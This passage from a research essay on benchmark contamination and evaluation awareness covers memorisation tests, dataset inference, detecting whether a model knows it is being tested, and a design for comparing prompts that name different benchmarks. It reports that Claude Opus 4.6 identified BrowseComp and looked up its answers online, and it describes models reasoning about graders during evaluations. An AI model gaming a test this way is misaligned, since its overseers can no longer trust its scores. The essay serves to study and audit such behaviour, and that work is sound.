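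In the most striking example, GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash only the benchmark's name and an item number, django__django-11099, and asked it to reproduce the task and its fix word for word. The bug was that Django, a Python framework for building websites, accepted usernames ending in a line break, and the fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in two text patterns. Gemini reproduced both changed lines with the correct file and line numbers, but got the title of the bug report slightly wrong.

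OpenAI's example is about the closest published evidence of a stated cue making a model recall a particular answer, but it is less clear that the benchmark's name was responsible. SWE-bench takes the number in its item names from the original change on GitHub, the site that hosts Django's code, so "django" and "11099" identify the fix even for a model with no knowledge of SWE-bench. The example doesn't include the same request without the benchmark's name.

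In the other two examples, the models received more help. GPT-5.2 received an item number and a phrase from the bug report about not querying the database when the username is missing. It replied with the exact condition from the fix, including the part about a missing password, which the phrase didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 received an item number and a description of the problem, and quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

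When OpenAI used the same persistent questioning on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix. This makes it less likely that the examples from SWE-bench Verified were just good guesses.

However, the audit shows only what models can recall when prompts are designed to make them recall. It doesn't report how many of the 500 fixes they could reproduce, and an example that took up to 15 adaptive attempts is weak evidence about a normal run, in which the model is asked to repair code. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether a model tends to reproduce its training data without such pressure, and calls this tendency memorisation propensity. There is some evidence that models recall benchmark details in ordinary runs too, since GPT-5.2's reasoning on one task mentioned a parameter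 that only the hidden tests required. How often this changes a score is still unknown.

### Memory of rows in a table

Tabular data allow a more detailed diagnosis, because a table's column names, overall patterns and individual rows are easy to test separately. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024) distinguishes three things a model may have acquired. Knowledge covers facts about the dataset, such as its column names. Learning means picking up the relations between columns, which would also help with new rows. Memorisation means knowing more about particular rows than anyone could infer from those relations.

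They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for memorisation in four ways:

1. The header test gives the model the first few rows of the file and asks for the next ones.
2. The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
3. The feature completion test hides one nearly unique value, such as a passenger's name, and supplies the rest of the row.
4. The first token test asks only for the first fragment of the next row and compares the model's accuracy with simple guessing.

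Chat models may not continue a data file unless shown how, so the prompts first demonstrate the task with examples from other datasets, which reveal nothing about the dataset being tested.

The header test succeeded on all seven datasets openly available online. It failed on the other three: a medical dataset that had never been public, a credit dataset that requires a signed agreement, and a competition dataset newer than the models. On four of the seven open datasets, GPT-4 could also complete rows from random places in the file. On the remaining three open datasets, including the census dataset Adult Income, both models could reproduce the opening rows but failed the other tests. Bordt and colleagues suggest that this is because online tutorials often print the first few rows of a file.

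Sainz and colleagues had ChatGPT recite CoNLL-2003. This was in effect a header test, which checks whether a model can reproduce the beginning of a dataset. A better test would use sentences from random places in the test split.

Bordt and colleagues then measured accuracy, which the text-completion studies did not. GPT-4 correctly predicted survival for 98% of passengers in the Kaggle Titanic dataset after seeing 20 examples. The best conventional method got 84% after training on everything outside the test set. Bordt and colleagues attribute GPT-4's score to memorisation because it could also recite the passenger data. On Spaceship Titanic, the newer competition dataset with a similar format, GPT-4 got 69% and the best conventional method 80%. The two tasks may differ in difficulty, but it's hard to think of another explanation for the 98%. The result is good evidence that memory can raise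 a score, but it doesn't show that the prompt had to name the dataset.

### Testing a whole dataset at once

A model usually assigns slightly higher probabilities to text from its training data than to other text, so researchers who can see those probabilities can look for signs of memory without making the model recite anything. For a single passage, the difference is normally too small to be useful, and studies have mistaken other differences for it. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) examined a method that seemed to separate Wikipedia text the model had trained on from text written later. When they replaced the training text with older passages the model had never seen, the method separated the two sets about as well as before, so it was probably detecting the age of the text.

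Maini and colleagues therefore combined weak evidence from many passages, a method they call dataset inference. It needs a suspect set, which may have been in the training data, and a validation set of the same kind of text that certainly wasn't. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each set into halves, A and B.
2. Calculate 52 scores for every passage in the A halves. These include how surprising the model finds the passage, how this changes after small alterations, and how it compares with another model's reaction.
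3. Train a linear model on the A halves to combine the scores into one value, with 0 as the target for suspect passages and 1 for validation passages.
4. Apply the linear model to the B halves and test whether the suspect passages have a lower average value than the validation passages.

The final step is a one-sided t-test. If m is the average value in a B half, s its standard deviation and n the number of passages, the usual statistic is:

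t = (m_val − m_sus) / √(s²_val / n_val + s²_sus / n_sus)

The null hypothesis is that m_sus is at least as large as m_val, as expected if the model hadn't trained on the suspect set. A large positive t is evidence against this. The test uses B, so a pattern that separated the A halves only by chance won't count as evidence of training. Maini and colleagues repeat the test with ten random divisions of the data, combine the p-values, and report that the model trained on the suspect set if the combined p-value is below 0.1.

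They tried it on Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection called the Pile. With 1,000 passages from each set, the test detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile. It raised no false alarm when they compared two sets the model had never seen.

The matched validation set is the difficult requirement. It must come from the same distribution as the suspect set, so that membership in the training data is the only systematic difference between them. The Pile has such a set because its makers held back part of each source. A benchmark's owners could create one by withholding a random sample of items before publication, but few outside auditors will have one. The obvious substitute is to treat the benchmark's training split as the suspect set and use its test split for comparison.

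Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran the test on three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model with documented training data. It correctly detected training on GSM8K's training split. But at all three sizes, it also falsely indicated training on the training splits of DROP, a reading benchmark, and MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark. Zarzecki et al. suggest that the training and test splits differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that the test may have detected this difference instead.

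A list of the datasets used in training may miss stray copies. Anand searched OLMo 2's training text for 15-word passages from the 346 MATH-500 problems that were long enough to check, and found matches for 183 of them. Some of the apparent false alarms about DROP and MMLU might therefore be correct. Someone using the test on a closed model couldn't tell whether an alarm was false, because they wouldn't have the training records to check.

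When Zarzecki and colleagues applied the test to seven medical models that had trained on MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions, it also failed to detect the training in any of them. They tried two other methods: a version of dataset inference that generates its own validation set, and CoDeC, which checks whether showing the model another item from the same dataset makes it less confident. Across all three methods, 201 of 335 results were correct. The dataset inference method needs far more text than most benchmarks contain, and CoDeC couldn't reliably tell a training split from a test split.

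Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, offer another option for open models, which is to train the model briefly on the benchmark and measure how much its internal representations change. In experiments, their score tracked the true share of contaminated text almost perfectly. But one of their three test collections was the same Wikipedia collection, divided by date, that had produced misleading results for earlier methods.

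### What a positive and a negative result license

If a model reproduces a long passage that it couldn't have guessed, that item or a copy of it was almost certainly in the training data. This makes item recall a plausible explanation and justifies a careful comparison of prompts. A positive result from dataset inference is similarly strong evidence only if the validation set closely matches the benchmark, and even then it applies to the dataset as a whole and doesn't identify which items the model can recall.

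Neither result measures how many points of the score came from memory. GPT-4 could complete random rows of OpenML Diabetes, a medical dataset, as it could with Titanic, yet it predicted the diagnosis correctly 75% of the time, compared with 78% for logistic regression, one of the simplest conventional methods. So a model can have memorised rows of a dataset and still have no visible advantage over a method that has memorised nothing.

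The link between recall and accuracy needs to be measured separately, and *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) is a rare study that does so. It measured recall by giving models the first 40% of well-known riddles and scoring their completions with ROUGE-L. It then compared recall with accuracy on the original riddles and on altered versions whose familiar answers no longer applied. For each standard deviation of extra recall, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the originals and fell by 24% on the altered versions. If better recall only reflected a more capable model, we would expect it to help with both. The study didn't vary whether the models were told where the riddles came from, so it supports the claim that memory affects scores but doesn't test whether cues affect recall.

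A negative result is weaker evidence, because a model may have memorized a dataset even if a test fails to extract it. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4 denied knowing the column names of the credit dataset, but Bordt and colleagues obtained them with a better prompt. When Golchin and Surdeanu asked GPT-4 to recite the opening items of their 14 splits, it produced none, and they suspected a filter against reproducing copyrighted text.

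Training on a benchmark can also benefit a model without leaving it able to recite the text. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral on the answers to 1,000 WMDP questions but not the questions, and the guided test did not detect it (p = 0.99). *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports that an adapted guided test also couldn't distinguish contaminated models from clean ones. Models trained on the output or weights of other models raise a similar concern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reportedly completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly, but a model built from it completed only 2.6% in Anand's tests. The derived model may have kept some of the advantage after losing the exact wording, though nobody has shown that it did.

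A negative result is stronger evidence if the same prompts work on something the model is known to remember. An auditor could first try them on a famous text or dataset, or on an open model deliberately trained on a few of the benchmark's items. If the prompts work there but fail on many random test items, large-scale item recall becomes less likely. The auditor should then report only that these prompts found no recall, and include the prompts and the number of items tried.

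The comparison of prompts is still necessary because the completion tests all check whether a model can reproduce text, and a model may know a benchmark's labelling convention without being able to recite any items.

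## Testing whether the model can tell which test it is taking

A model that has learned a benchmark's labelling rules may still fail to identify the benchmark when the prompt contains no explicit cue. For example, it could have learned every rule in CoNLL-2003 and still treat the lamb sentence as an ordinary headline.

Work on recognition often merges three questions: whether the model detects that it is taking a test, whether it identifies which test, and whether doing so changes its answers. A model may infer from a multiple-choice layout that it is taking an exam without identifying which one, or it may identify the benchmark and still give the same answers. Most of the published evidence is about whether models detect a test at all. Detecting a test would be enough for a general test effect, but convention recall also requires identifying the benchmark.

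### Does the model know that it is taking a test?

The usual method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. The transcript may be a chat or a record of an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nine leading models in that study reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts.

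AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It measures how well a set of scores ranks one group above another. If we pick one test transcript and one real transcript at random, the AUROC is the probability that the test transcript has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(s_test > s_real) + ½ P(s_test = s_real)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three test transcripts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of test and real transcripts, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. That is the share of pairs ranked correctly, not the share of transcripts classified correctly. A news article, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, calls the 0.95 a "hit rate", but a hit rate depends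 on the cutoff score for labelling a transcript "test", and AUROC doesn't.

In EvalDetectBench, the score for a transcript comes from up to five questions, each with two possible answers. If v_k is 1 when the model answers "test" to question k and 0 when it doesn't, the score is the share of "test" answers:

P(eval) = (v_1 + … + v_K) / K

Needham and colleagues picked five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues started with 20 questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to search for the best combination for each model. This raised AUROC by up to 0.08 for three of six leading models and did not help the other three. No question was among the best for all six.

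GPT-5.4's answers about SWE-bench depended heavily on how the question was worded. Asked whether the interaction came from a benchmark or from real use, it chose the benchmark for at least 89% of the transcripts. Asked whether the motive was to get a practical task done or to measure the model, it chose measurement for at most 5% of the same transcripts. Both answers are defensible, since SWE-bench consists of real bug reports, but someone who had asked only about motive would have concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't recognise the test.

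The full comparison used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models, with GPT-5.4 at 0.83 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.87. None of the twelve is newer than March 2026, so today's models probably do better.

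It is unclear how models compare with people at this. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that the human score in Needham and colleagues' study was about 0.92, well above the best model's 0.83. But *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from 2025 and earlier on a range of cognitive tasks, and the only one on which the median model beat all three human groups (engineers, doctoral students and high-school students) was judging which stage of a model's life a text came from, such as evaluation or deployment.

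### How far to trust a high score

A high P(eval) on a benchmark means little without a comparison, because models also give real work a substantial P(eval). Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions produced by the same six models, and the average P(eval) was about 0.5. A model that gives an auditor's benchmark 0.6 may therefore barely distinguish it from real work.

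The judges' ratings also depended on the style of the model that had produced the session. All of the judges rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The researchers then discarded the original replies and had each judge answer the user's first message itself before classifying the result. This time, the judges rated the tasks that users had given to Opus 4.5 as the most like tests. So part of the judges' apparent ability to tell tests from real use is a reaction to another model's prose.

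Asking the question may raise suspicion. AUROC partly corrects for this, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction fails if the question raises suspicion more for ambiguous real conversations than for obvious tests. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also have to assume, without having tested it, that the models answer honestly.

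Companies look for unprompted signs of awareness in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls reasoning there about how the model will be graded or rewarded "verbalized metagaming". OpenAI counts evaluation awareness as one kind of metagaming. In September 2026, OpenAI added to the card that readers should weigh the absence of observed failures against the evaluation-awareness findings.

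The model's successor showed more signs of being aware that it was being evaluated. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists this among the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). He thinks it safe to assume that, without a change of course, future Astra models will always be aware of being evaluated. Two releases are little evidence for such a strong forecast, although its direction matches the trend in EvalDetectBench. However, a model that writes about a grader hasn't necessarily identified which benchmark the grader is using.

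Reading a model's written reasoning also won't reveal awareness that the model doesn't express. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models without a reasoning mode mention being tested in under 1% of cases, but their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. Counting these mentions therefore gives a minimum estimate of how often models are aware of being tested, and asking them directly gives something closer to a maximum.

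### The situation or the format?

The main objection is that the signal may come from the prompt's format. Benchmarks tend to have rigid templates and lettered options, while real users write loosely. A model, or a detector that researchers build on top of it, could use these differences to distinguish benchmark prompts from real users' prompts without any concept of a test.

Devbunova checked this with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) and predicts a label, in this case "evaluation" or "deployment". Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and real chats, so the label and the format always change together. Devbunova separated them by building four groups of prompts:

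- questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, in their usual format
- opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, as tests in a casual format
- real messages to chatbots from a collection called ShareGPT
- the ShareGPT messages again, after another model had rewritten them as multiple-choice or structured maths questions

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on the benchmark questions and the real messages, matched for length. She trained a second probe on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

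| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classified almost all real messages as evaluation once they were rewritten to look like benchmark questions. When the rewriting made the messages formal and academic but kept their structure, the share classified as evaluation stayed near zero. The probe was therefore responding to the template rather than the tone.

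The second probe may have succeeded by recognizing datasets, although Devbunova takes its success as a sign that it learned the real difference between evaluation and deployment. Its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, so it could have learned what MuTual lines look like and that they carry the label "evaluation". The opening line of a casual dialogue contains very little to suggest a test, so dataset recognition explains the 100% more easily. If so, the probe tested something closer to what matters for identity cues, but it had labelled examples to learn from, and nothing shows that Llama itself uses the information.

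The same problem appears when researchers ask the models directly. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models on 500 of Needham and colleagues' chat transcripts. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. The researchers then gave 32 models Devbunova's four groups of prompts, and the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models recognised more than 90% of the real benchmark questions, but they also took nearly all the reformatted user messages for tests.

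These models had at most 32 billion parameters. EvalDetectBench didn't put real messages into benchmark templates, so it is unknown how much of Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.89 would remain if it had. A stronger model might identify real messages despite the template, or it might just have learned more templates.

Reliance on format is a serious problem when testing whether a model understands its situation, but less of one when studying benchmark identity, because format is itself an inferred cue. A model that recognises C-Eval from its opening line has still recognised C-Eval. But the auditor needs to know that the template was responsible, because the template is much easier to change than the questions.

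### Does it know which benchmark?

Computer vision researchers have tested whether a model can identify which dataset an image comes from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) described a game called "Name That Dataset!", in which players match images to their datasets. They also trained a simple classifier on images from 12 datasets, and it identified the source of 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the exercise with a modern neural network and three much larger datasets that were intended to be diverse. The network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

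Both results show that a dataset can be recognisable even when its makers tried to prevent this. But the classifiers learned to recognise the datasets from labelled examples. A language model given one item and a list of dataset names has no such examples in the prompt, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. An audit therefore needs a trained classifier to measure how recognisable the items are and a test of the model itself to check whether it recognises them.

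The test reverses Golchin and Surdeanu's guided prompt, which gives the model a dataset's name and asks for the text. For CoNLL-2003, it could go like this:

1. **Choose the items.** Take about 200 sentences from random places in the test split and remove every stated cue.
2. **Choose the lookalikes.** Take as many sentences from each of three other datasets, such as OntoNotes, ACE 2005 and FinNER. The first two overlap with CoNLL-2003 in subject matter and the third has the same four labels.
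3. **Add items from no benchmark.** Use recent news, and also Reuters stories from 1996 that the makers of CoNLL-2003 left out.
4. **Use one template for everything.** Otherwise the model may identify the template, as Devbunova's usual probe did.
5. **Ask for the source.** Show one item at a time and offer a closed list: the four datasets and "none of these". Shuffle the options each time, and turn off web access.
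6. **Train a simple text classifier.** Give it labelled items from the same sources, with none of the test items among them. Logistic regression on counts of words and short letter sequences is enough.
7. **Score both on the same items.** Report how often each source is mistaken for each of the others, not just the overall accuracy.

The question about which benchmark an item comes from should go in a separate conversation from the task, because reading a list of benchmark names could change the labels the model gives afterward.

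Li and colleagues' experience with wording applies here too. An auditor should write several versions of the question, choose the best one for each model using a small part of the data, and report results only on the rest. A single version may suit one model and not another, which would make the second look less familiar with the benchmark than it is.

### Scoring the guesses

With five options, uniform guessing gets 20% right, and on 200 items it would rarely get more than 26%. But models don't guess uniformly. CoNLL-2003 is famous, so a model might choose it for any sentence with names in it and get every CoNLL-2003 item right. A better measure subtracts the false alarms:

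recognition = H − F

The score is H − F, where H is the share of CoNLL-2003 items that the model attributes to CoNLL-2003 (hits) and F is the share of other items that it attributes to CoNLL-2003 (false alarms). A model that attributes every item to CoNLL-2003 scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model with 80% hits and 70% false alarms scores only 0.10, while one with 60% hits and 5% false alarms scores 0.55, even though it identifies fewer of the CoNLL-2003 items.

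The unused Reuters stories should stay out of F because mistakes on them have a different meaning. If the model attributes them to CoNLL-2003 as often as it does the real items, it has recognised the kind of text, which could be enough for it to recall the labelling rules. That result points towards convention recall. If the model can separate the real items from the unused stories, it has probably memorised the sentences themselves, which points towards item recall. Neither result shows that the memory affects any labels.

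The names on the list can also hint at the answers. "FinNER" suggests finance, so a model that has never seen the dataset could match it to a loan agreement. Testers can guard against this by adding a made-up name that sounds just as suitable. If the model picks the made-up name about as often as the real one, it is probably matching names to subject matter.

The classifier's accuracy helps explain the language model's. If the classifier identifies 90% of the items and the language model does no better than guessing, the text contains plenty of clues that the language model either hasn't learned or doesn't use. If both fail, the items may have few distinguishing features once they share a template. If the language model matches the classifier, it shows familiarity with the datasets, since its prompt contained no labelled examples. If it beats the classifier, it may have memorized individual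 items, or it may be using general knowledge that word counts don't capture, such as which politicians were in office in 1996.

To find out which cues matter, an auditor can use Devbunova's crossed design, putting CoNLL-2003 sentences in OntoNotes' usual template and OntoNotes sentences in CoNLL-2003's. If the model names the benchmark the template comes from, it is relying on the format and the list of labels. If it names the benchmark the sentence comes from, changing the template won't hide the benchmark. The classifier should be given the same mixtures so that its score can be compared with the model's.

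A model that recognises a benchmark when asked may not do so during an ordinary run, when nobody has mentioned benchmarks. Searching the saved reasoning from ordinary runs can help show whether it does. Useful search targets are the benchmark's name and details that the prompt didn't contain, like the ARC-AGI colours that Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model has no information about the benchmark's identity. When Nayan and colleagues rewrote questions from a test in which models judge whether their developers are overseeing them, Gemma2-9B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe of its activations could still separate the two kinds of question almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.98), so the model had information that its answers didn't reflect. The same could happen with a benchmark's identity. If a model fails to name the source,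 inferred cues are less likely to affect its score, but they still could. The failure also doesn't predict what the model would do if the prompt stated the name.

### Does recognition change the answers?

Nayan and colleagues tested how a model's behaviour changes with the situation described in the prompt, but did not measure its accuracy. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added sentence about the situation, and had another model judge the replies. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real.

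Both sentences reduced compliance by about five points, perhaps because either one makes the request seem more serious. If the models had simply behaved better when tested, the two sentences should have had opposite effects. The study also found that models with a higher AUROC on the chat transcripts were less affected by such framing (a correlation of −0.79), even after allowing for model size. An auditor therefore can't infer the size of an effect from how well a model recognises tests.

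The best-known case of a model identifying its benchmark and using that knowledge comes from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it in early 2026. According to The Decoder, on two problems the model suspected that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and obtained the answers online. It checked one answer with an ordinary search and submitted the other directly.

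The model didn't recognise BrowseComp immediately. In one run it made hundreds of failed searches before it suspected it was being tested, and it first guessed GAIA, another benchmark for agents. A closed-list test that included GAIA as a lookalike might well have recorded a failure. Once the model suspected a test, it identified BrowseComp by searching the web, which a model without web access can't do.

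The effect on the score was tiny. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes 11 flagged cases in which the model, working as a team of agents, reached an answer in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those problems, the model still got eight right, so the score fell by three problems, from 86.81% to 86.57%. A summary of Anthropic's post *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* attributes most of the contamination to ordinary leaks, such as papers and blog posts that contained answers. The two problems in which the model identified the benchmark could account for at most 0.16 points.

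Suspecting a benchmark may even have lowered the model's score. The Decoder reports 16 more problems in which the model tried the same strategy and failed. In four cases, it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply.

BrowseComp shows that identifying a benchmark can change an answer, but the model found the answers on the web during the test rather than recalling them from training. The questions also have factual answers, so there was no labelling convention to remember. The case is weak evidence about a model that labels Reuters sentences with no tools, but it is a good reason to turn off web access when testing for memory, or at least to log every page the model opens.

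For a model without web access, an auditor can use the source-identification test as a rough check by comparing the model's accuracy on items whose source it named correctly with its accuracy on the rest. A gap would at most suggest that knowing the benchmark raises the score, because the most recognisable items may also be the most widely copied, and the model could recall their answers without using the benchmark's identity. Those items may also be easier. To separate these explanations, the auditor has to keep the items the same and change what the prompt reveals about their source.

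## Comparing prompts with the right name, a wrong name, an invented name and no name

No published study appears to have scored one finished model on the same items with and without the benchmark's name. The experiment would be easy to run, because only one line of the prompt has to change. Comparisons between different items are weaker evidence. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a diagnostic benchmark for models that make decisions inside larger AI systems, warns that its own comparison between tasks that name their source and tasks that don't may reflect a task's difficulty or a model's specialisation.

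### What comes closest

Golchin and Surdeanu's guided prompt is the clearest forerunner of this comparison, but they used it to measure overlap between texts, not accuracy. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy, but they compared two ways of training a model. A few other studies changed something close to the dataset's name.

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) removed the subject name from its prompts, both with and without worked examples, and found minimal changes in the scores. This is mildly reassuring, but a subject name reveals much less about a question's source than a benchmark name does. *DMCD* (2026), which uses a language model to infer causal relationships between the variables in a dataset, removed dataset names in a check for memorised answers. It also replaced the variables' names with X₁, X₂ and so on, and heavily rephrased their descriptions. It found no evidence that memory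 explained the results, but because it made these changes together, the check can't isolate the effect of the dataset name.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested how naming a source affects a model's scores, though their sources were websites rather than benchmarks. They trained one small model in the ordinary way and another with each document's web address in front of it for most of the training. At test time they put a web address suited to the task before each prompt, such as the invented www.factquizmaster.com. With the address, the ordinary model's average over ten benchmarks rose from 55.7% to 55.8%, and the other model's rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. Both changes are small and come from a single training run per model, but they fit the idea that a source's name affects a model more if it has learned to connect such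 names with text.

Evidence is also limited on whether signalling a test of any kind changes a model's scores. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same calculations in an exam-like prompt and in a casual one. Over 50 runs of each, the exam-like prompt produced one more correct answer at medium reasoning effort (2 percentage points) and six more at high effort (12 points). When the exam-like instructions were in Urdu, accuracy rose by 8 points at medium effort and fell by 12.5 at high effort. The exam-like prompts also called for step-by-step working, whereas the casual ones called for only the answer, so the comparison can't show whether mentioning a test caused the differences.

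### Four versions of one prompt

Suppose each item is a sentence from CoNLL-2003 with one word or phrase marked, and the model has to reply with one of the four labels or "none". Every reply is then either right or wrong, which makes the analysis easier than with F1. The auditor sends each item four times, in separate conversations, changing only the first line.

| Condition | First line |
|---|---|
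| No name | The sentence below comes from a larger collection of sentences. |
| Invented name | The sentence below comes from the TarNEL-2003 benchmark. |
| Wrong name | The sentence below comes from the ACE-2005 benchmark. |
| Right name | The sentence below comes from the CoNLL-2003 benchmark. |

The score with the right name minus the score with the invented name is the effect of this benchmark's identity, because both prompts mention a benchmark but only one names a benchmark the model could have seen in training. The score with the invented name minus the score with no name is the effect of mentioning a test at all. These two effects add up to the difference between the right name and no name. Most people would probably measure that difference first, but it is hard to interpret on its own because it combines both effects.

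The wrong name should push errors towards the other benchmark's conventions. ACE treats "American" as a geopolitical entity, like the country, so a model that remembers ACE's rules should answer "location" for "German" more often when the prompt names ACE. Naming MUC should instead lead to more answers of "none". A drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence, since a misleading line might just distract the model. The auditor should therefore take the items on which the two benchmarks' rules disagree and count how often the model gives the other benchmark's answer, both with the wrong name and with the invented one. OntoNotes would be a poor choice here because its label for nationalities isn't on the list. (Swapping the labels' definitions is a separate experiment, which can also affect a model with no memory of either benchmark.)

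Everything except the name has to stay the same. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) is a good example of this kind of control. It compares six prompts for labelling the same document with categories like ENVIRONMENTALISM_POSITIVE. The prompts differ only in the information they give about the labels and in the one instruction sentence that mentions it. The parts keep the same order, and three of the prompts share the same eight examples. In a comparison of names, the first line should stay in the same place and have about the same number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The labels, their order and the requested answer format should be identical. An extra phrase such as "label it as the dataset does" would have to appear with every name or with none.

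The four versions should also run in random order over the same period, as Ahmed and colleagues did with their prompts. If all the no-name prompts run on Monday and the rest on Thursday, an unannounced model update between those days could look like an effect of the name.

An invented name may not be neutral. Gao and colleagues also tested two real web addresses, without worked examples, on the model they had trained with addresses. Putting www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, before the questions raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 6.2 points, while boards.4chan.org, a message board known for offensive content, lowered it by 1.1. Neither site is a benchmark, so the gain must have come from what the model associated with the address. "ExpertNER" or a name that resembles a real dataset's could have a similar effect. It is safer to use four or five dull invented names, check on the web that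 nobody has used them, and report the result for each. If their results differ from one another by as much as the right name's result differs from their average, the right name has no clear effect.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model labels 1,000 items under each of the four conditions. It gets 78.0% right with no name, 78.5% with the invented name, 75.0% with the wrong name and 83.0% with the right name.

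The most important comparison is between the right name and the invented one. Both prompts use the same items, so each item falls into one of four groups: the model answers it correctly under both names, only under the right name, only under the invented name, or under neither.

| | Correct with the invented name | Incorrect with the invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the right name | 750 | 80 |
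| Incorrect with the right name | 35 | 135 |

The 750 items that the model got right both times and the 135 that it got wrong both times don't contribute to the difference. Let b be the number of items that it got right only with the right name (80), c the number that it got right only with the invented name (35), and n the number of items. Then:

effect = (b − c) / n = (80 − 35) / 1,000 = 4.5 points

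To see how much chance could have moved this figure, give each item a value of 1 if it counts towards b, −1 if it counts towards c, and 0 otherwise. The effect is the average of these values. Their variance is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)², and dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(115 − 2.025) / 1,000 = 1.06 points

The 95% interval is the effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.4 to 6.6 points. McNemar's test compares b with c. If the name made no difference, an item whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 80 to 35 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

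An analyst with only the two percentages would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of items. The interval would then be much wider, from about 1 to 8 points, because it would include the variation in difficulty between items, which pairing removes. An evaluation should therefore save the result for every item as well as the total.

The other contrasts work in the same way. Suppose the model got 30 items right only with the invented name and 25 only with no name. The effect of being told of a test is then 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 2.0, so it could easily be zero. If the model got 40 items right only with the wrong name and 75 only with the invented one, the wrong name lowered the score by 3.5 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.6. In this example, the model responds to which benchmark the prompt names, and being told of a test does little or nothing by itself.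 The 4.5 points could still come from item recall, convention recall or both.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, and in CoNLL-2003 they often aren't. If the name leads a model to label the second team in "Anaheim at Buffalo" as a location, its answers on all 41 fixtures of that form may change together. The formula would count them as 41 pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) tested models that return a probability for each option on a list. In a check where the true average effect was zero, intervals that treated the items as independent still indicated an effect 38% to 46% of the time.

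Bodner's remedy was to resample whole classes of items. For CoNLL-2003, an auditor could resample whole news stories, or group items by the convention that determines their correct labels. This also works for F1, which has no simple right-or-wrong value for each item. The auditor repeatedly draws stories at random, recalculates both F1 scores for each draw, and takes the interval from the spread of the differences.

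### How many items it takes to detect one point

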